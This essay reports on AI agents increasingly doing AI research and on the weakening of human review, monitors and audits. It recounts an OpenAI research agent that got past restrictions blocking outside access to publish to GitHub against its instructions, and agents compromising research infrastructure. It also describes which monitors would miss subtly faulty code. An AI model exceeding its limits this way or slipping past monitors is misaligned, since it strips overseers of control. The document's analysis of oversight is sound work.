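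In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to rate its work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any area Anthropic measured. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

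In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These monitors could stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but they would probably let the training script through, because code that skips long conversations looks like ordinary work.

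That month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

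People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure doesn't measure how much the people understood, because an intervention can be anything from typing "try again" after an error message to reading the code and finding the mistake. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

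### Stable rates and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

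| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Not all of this was due to AI, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a factor of 1.46. Pull requests also got larger, so developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

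The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. Applying the table's percentages to the average developer, pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 8 to 9 a month, while those without one rose from about 13 to 35. Reviewers were doing slightly more careful work than before, but most of the additional code got no written comment from them.

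He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. They note that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient or the company has replaced them with software.

Reverts, where someone undoes a merged change, are better evidence. If lighter review had let through many changes that soon broke the product, reverts should have become more common, but their share of pull requests declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage.

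People revert a change only after someone notices a fault. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes used to be reverted, and less thorough review now lets through 10 more faulty ones. If people notice one of those 10 during the study, reverts rise from 20 to 21, which is easy to mistake for chance. The training script would never appear in the figures, because it keeps working.

Rates could also have stayed stable because human review had caught few serious faults, because the automated reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, or because the additional faults have not surfaced yet. A better test would be to plant known faults in code changes and compare how many each kind of review misses.

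Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate on changes with visible AI involvement, and to 46 percent on other changes. The drop could partly reflect cleaner or more repetitive code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for a project got theirs approved faster than its core members did.

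The share of code written by agents is hard to measure because agents don't always leave a trace. Amplifying (2026), a small tracking site, sampled 1,990 recent public GitHub pull requests and found traces of an agent in 17.8 percent of them as of 1 December.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on it. If the staff would fail on a quarter of the laboratory's projects, auditing 17 projects chosen at random would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on one project in twenty, the same chance would require 90 audits.

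An auditor might catch the fault in the training script by asking the engineer which conversations the new line removes. Under the proposal, the engineer wouldn't have to explain why the chatbot behaves as it does, because nobody fully understands that. No leading laboratory has tried such audits. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', but Bodkin and colleagues note that the commitment doesn't include testing what staff understand.

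### What a research agent needs

A system that writes formal proofs can be almost as confined as an oracle, since it needs little more than a computer and a proof assistant. An agent that studies how AI models behave has to train and run them, which takes chips, data, other people's software and often network access.

Operators can supply much of this without giving the agent internet access. They can copy papers, datasets and software onto internal machines, and have a person approve requests for anything else. They could also run every experiment themselves, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds in a few days, and someone who had to start each one by hand would soon be running code she hadn't read.

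OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed a case in which the restrictions on a research agent failed. OpenAI had designed the model, the same one that had disproved the conjecture about distances between points, to work unsupervised for very long periods. In an internal test, it found a useful improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

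OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, where the company's staff would see them. The contest's instructions asked entrants to submit through GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It got past restrictions meant to block outside access and published its change. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to influence anyone. It seems to have treated publication as part of the task. A confined-output design that removes an AI's reason to manipulate people might not prevent this, because an agent can also exceed its limits just to finish its work.

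OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six record-setting entries later cited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Claude had built another AI's research into its own method, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to release that research. The entrants could confirm that the change reduced the number of training steps, but that measurement wouldn't have revealed a side effect like the one in the flattery example.

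After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This evidence also comes from OpenAI itself, and mostly from situations similar to those it used to design the safeguards.

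OpenAI tightened its restrictions further that summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. The measures included network isolation, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The restrictions at first sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning, while teams adapted their work.

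In August OpenAI moved its new model, Astra, into more secure research environments. The company reports that computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the reduction. Researchers apparently moved much of their work to models with fewer restrictions, so confining the most capable model did little to reduce the total amount of training.
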